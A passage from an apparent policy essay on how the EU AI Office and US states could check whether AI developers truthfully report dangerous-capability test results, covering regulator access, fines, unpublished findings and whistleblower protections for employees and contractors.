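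The AI Office could use these powers to catch a false score. In the earlier hypothetical example, where a company reported a score of 65 as 40, at least 25 of the 100 answers were false. A random sample of five answers would include a false one about 77% of the time. But the company chooses the sample, and a company willing to falsify 25 answers could also pick five genuine ones. The AI Office would do better to choose the questions itself and have experts rerun them on the model.

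They would need a helpful-only version of the model, which Article 92 doesn't mention. A company might therefore offer access only to the product it sells, which would refuse many of the questions. A company that has signed the code would find that hard to defend, because the code's definition of a model includes versions with few or no safeguards. The Commission might find it harder to get such a version from a company that hasn't signed.

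The AI Office could best find omitted tests by requesting a complete list of the company's dangerous-capability evaluations, with the date, model version and purpose of each. It could then compare the list with the company's full report and ask about any differences. It still couldn't be sure that the list was complete, but a company that left out an alarming test would then be breaking the law, and its staff would know that. A company that keeps reasonable records could answer the request with little effort.

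Article 91 doesn't require the Commission to announce such requests or publish the answers, so if the AI Office says nothing, outsiders may not be able to tell whether it is investigating thoroughly or not at all.

A company could also resist by claiming that a request exposes trade secrets. In a 2024 ruling on trade secrets in competition investigations, the German Supreme Court required disclosure to be suitable, necessary and appropriate, and weighed the needs of the investigation against commercial confidentiality (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). An AI developer could use a similar argument to delay or narrow a request. The argument would be weaker against the Commission than against a competitor, because the Act obliges officials to protect the secrets they see.

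The Commission has more leverage than the states because it can impose larger fines. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* confirms that the maximum applies both to misleading information and to breaches of the main duties. A company with an annual turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. In California, the limit for one violation is $1 million, which a company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in every 26 minutes. Bad publicity or repeated violations could cost more, but the California penalty alone would hardly deter a large developer from hiding a result that threatened a launch.

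California's law also does not expressly give officials the power to test a model or demand the unredacted text. The attorney general would have to rely on general investigative powers or a lawsuit, and would first need a reason to suspect that the published summary was false.

### When the government knows and the public doesn't

A regulator that checks a result thoroughly may still never publish what it learns. A 2024 US government red-teaming study, in which testers tried to make AI systems misbehave, went unpublished. Officials may withhold findings to protect security, to keep their access to companies, or to avoid a political dispute.

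The state laws will do little to correct this. From January 2027, California's emergency office must publish an annual report on safety incidents, with the information anonymized and combined. Illinois must leave out of its reports anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Both states' reports cover incidents, so a worrying test score that hasn't yet led to harm would not normally appear.

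Giving results to a government is useful even if they aren't published. The Commission can order a company to reduce a risk, and a company that expects an expert to read its evidence has a reason to test more carefully. A private check is probably the best arrangement available for the four dangerous answers in the example. It is less satisfactory for the score, because outsiders can't tell whether the regulator understood the evidence or acted on it, a problem that Silicon Valley Bank's depositors also had.

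A regulator could answer much of this objection with a short public statement on each model. The regulator could confirm that it received the full report, disclose whether it repeated any tests, and say whether it considers the company's public summary fair. A detailed enough statement could also serve as the independent confirmation that McCaslin and colleagues accept in place of publication. Neither the EU code nor California's law requires such a statement.

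### Employees as a check

Employees may know about tests that no regulator has heard of. California protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, which should cover the people who run dangerous-capability evaluations. The company can't stop them from going to the attorney general or a federal authority, or punish them for it, if they have reasonable cause to believe one of two things:

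- The company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk.
- The company has broken the state's AI transparency law, for example by publishing a misleading statement.

If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that their report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large developers must also have an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give monthly updates to the person who raised a concern and share reports every quarter with directors and senior officers, except anyone accused in the report.

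Late changes to the bill removed contractors from this protection. That is a serious omission, since companies hire outsiders to write questions, grade answers and attack models. California's general whistleblower law gives employees in other jobs some protection when they report violations. But the new provisions don't specifically protect anyone who takes a concern to a newspaper.

A weak disclosure duty also limits what an employee can safely report. In the biology example, an employee might know that the company left the score of 65 out of its public summary. If the summary is otherwise accurate, the omission may be legal in California, and the employee would have to show a substantial danger instead. Under the EU code, the report to the AI Office must contain all relevant results, so the employee could point to a clear failure if the company left the score out of that report.

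The AI Office has an online tool for such reports. People with a professional connection to a model provider can use it anonymously, in any EU language, and upload documents to a secure inbox, according to *EU AI Office opens anonymous reporting channel for AI Act breaches* (2026). "Professional connection" seems broad enough to include contractors. The code's examples of good practice at a healthy company include not retaliating against people who give authorities information they reasonably believe to be true. Because this is only an example, employees have to rely mainly on EU and national whistleblower laws for protection.

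The rules in the other two states, Illinois and New York, are less settled in practice because neither law is in force yet. Davis Wright Tremaine lists stronger internal whistleblower duties among Illinois's additions to the shared template. The National Law Review says New York's law bans retaliation against employees who take serious concerns to their employer or the attorney general, but it seems to be describing the law before the March amendment, so an employee there would need to check the final text before relying on that protection.

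Anonymity may not protect someone who reports a withheld result. If only six people saw the score of 65, the company could probably work out who sent it to the regulator. The AI Office could make that harder by routinely asking every developer for a full list of its tests, so that a question about a missing test wouldn't reveal that someone had reported it.
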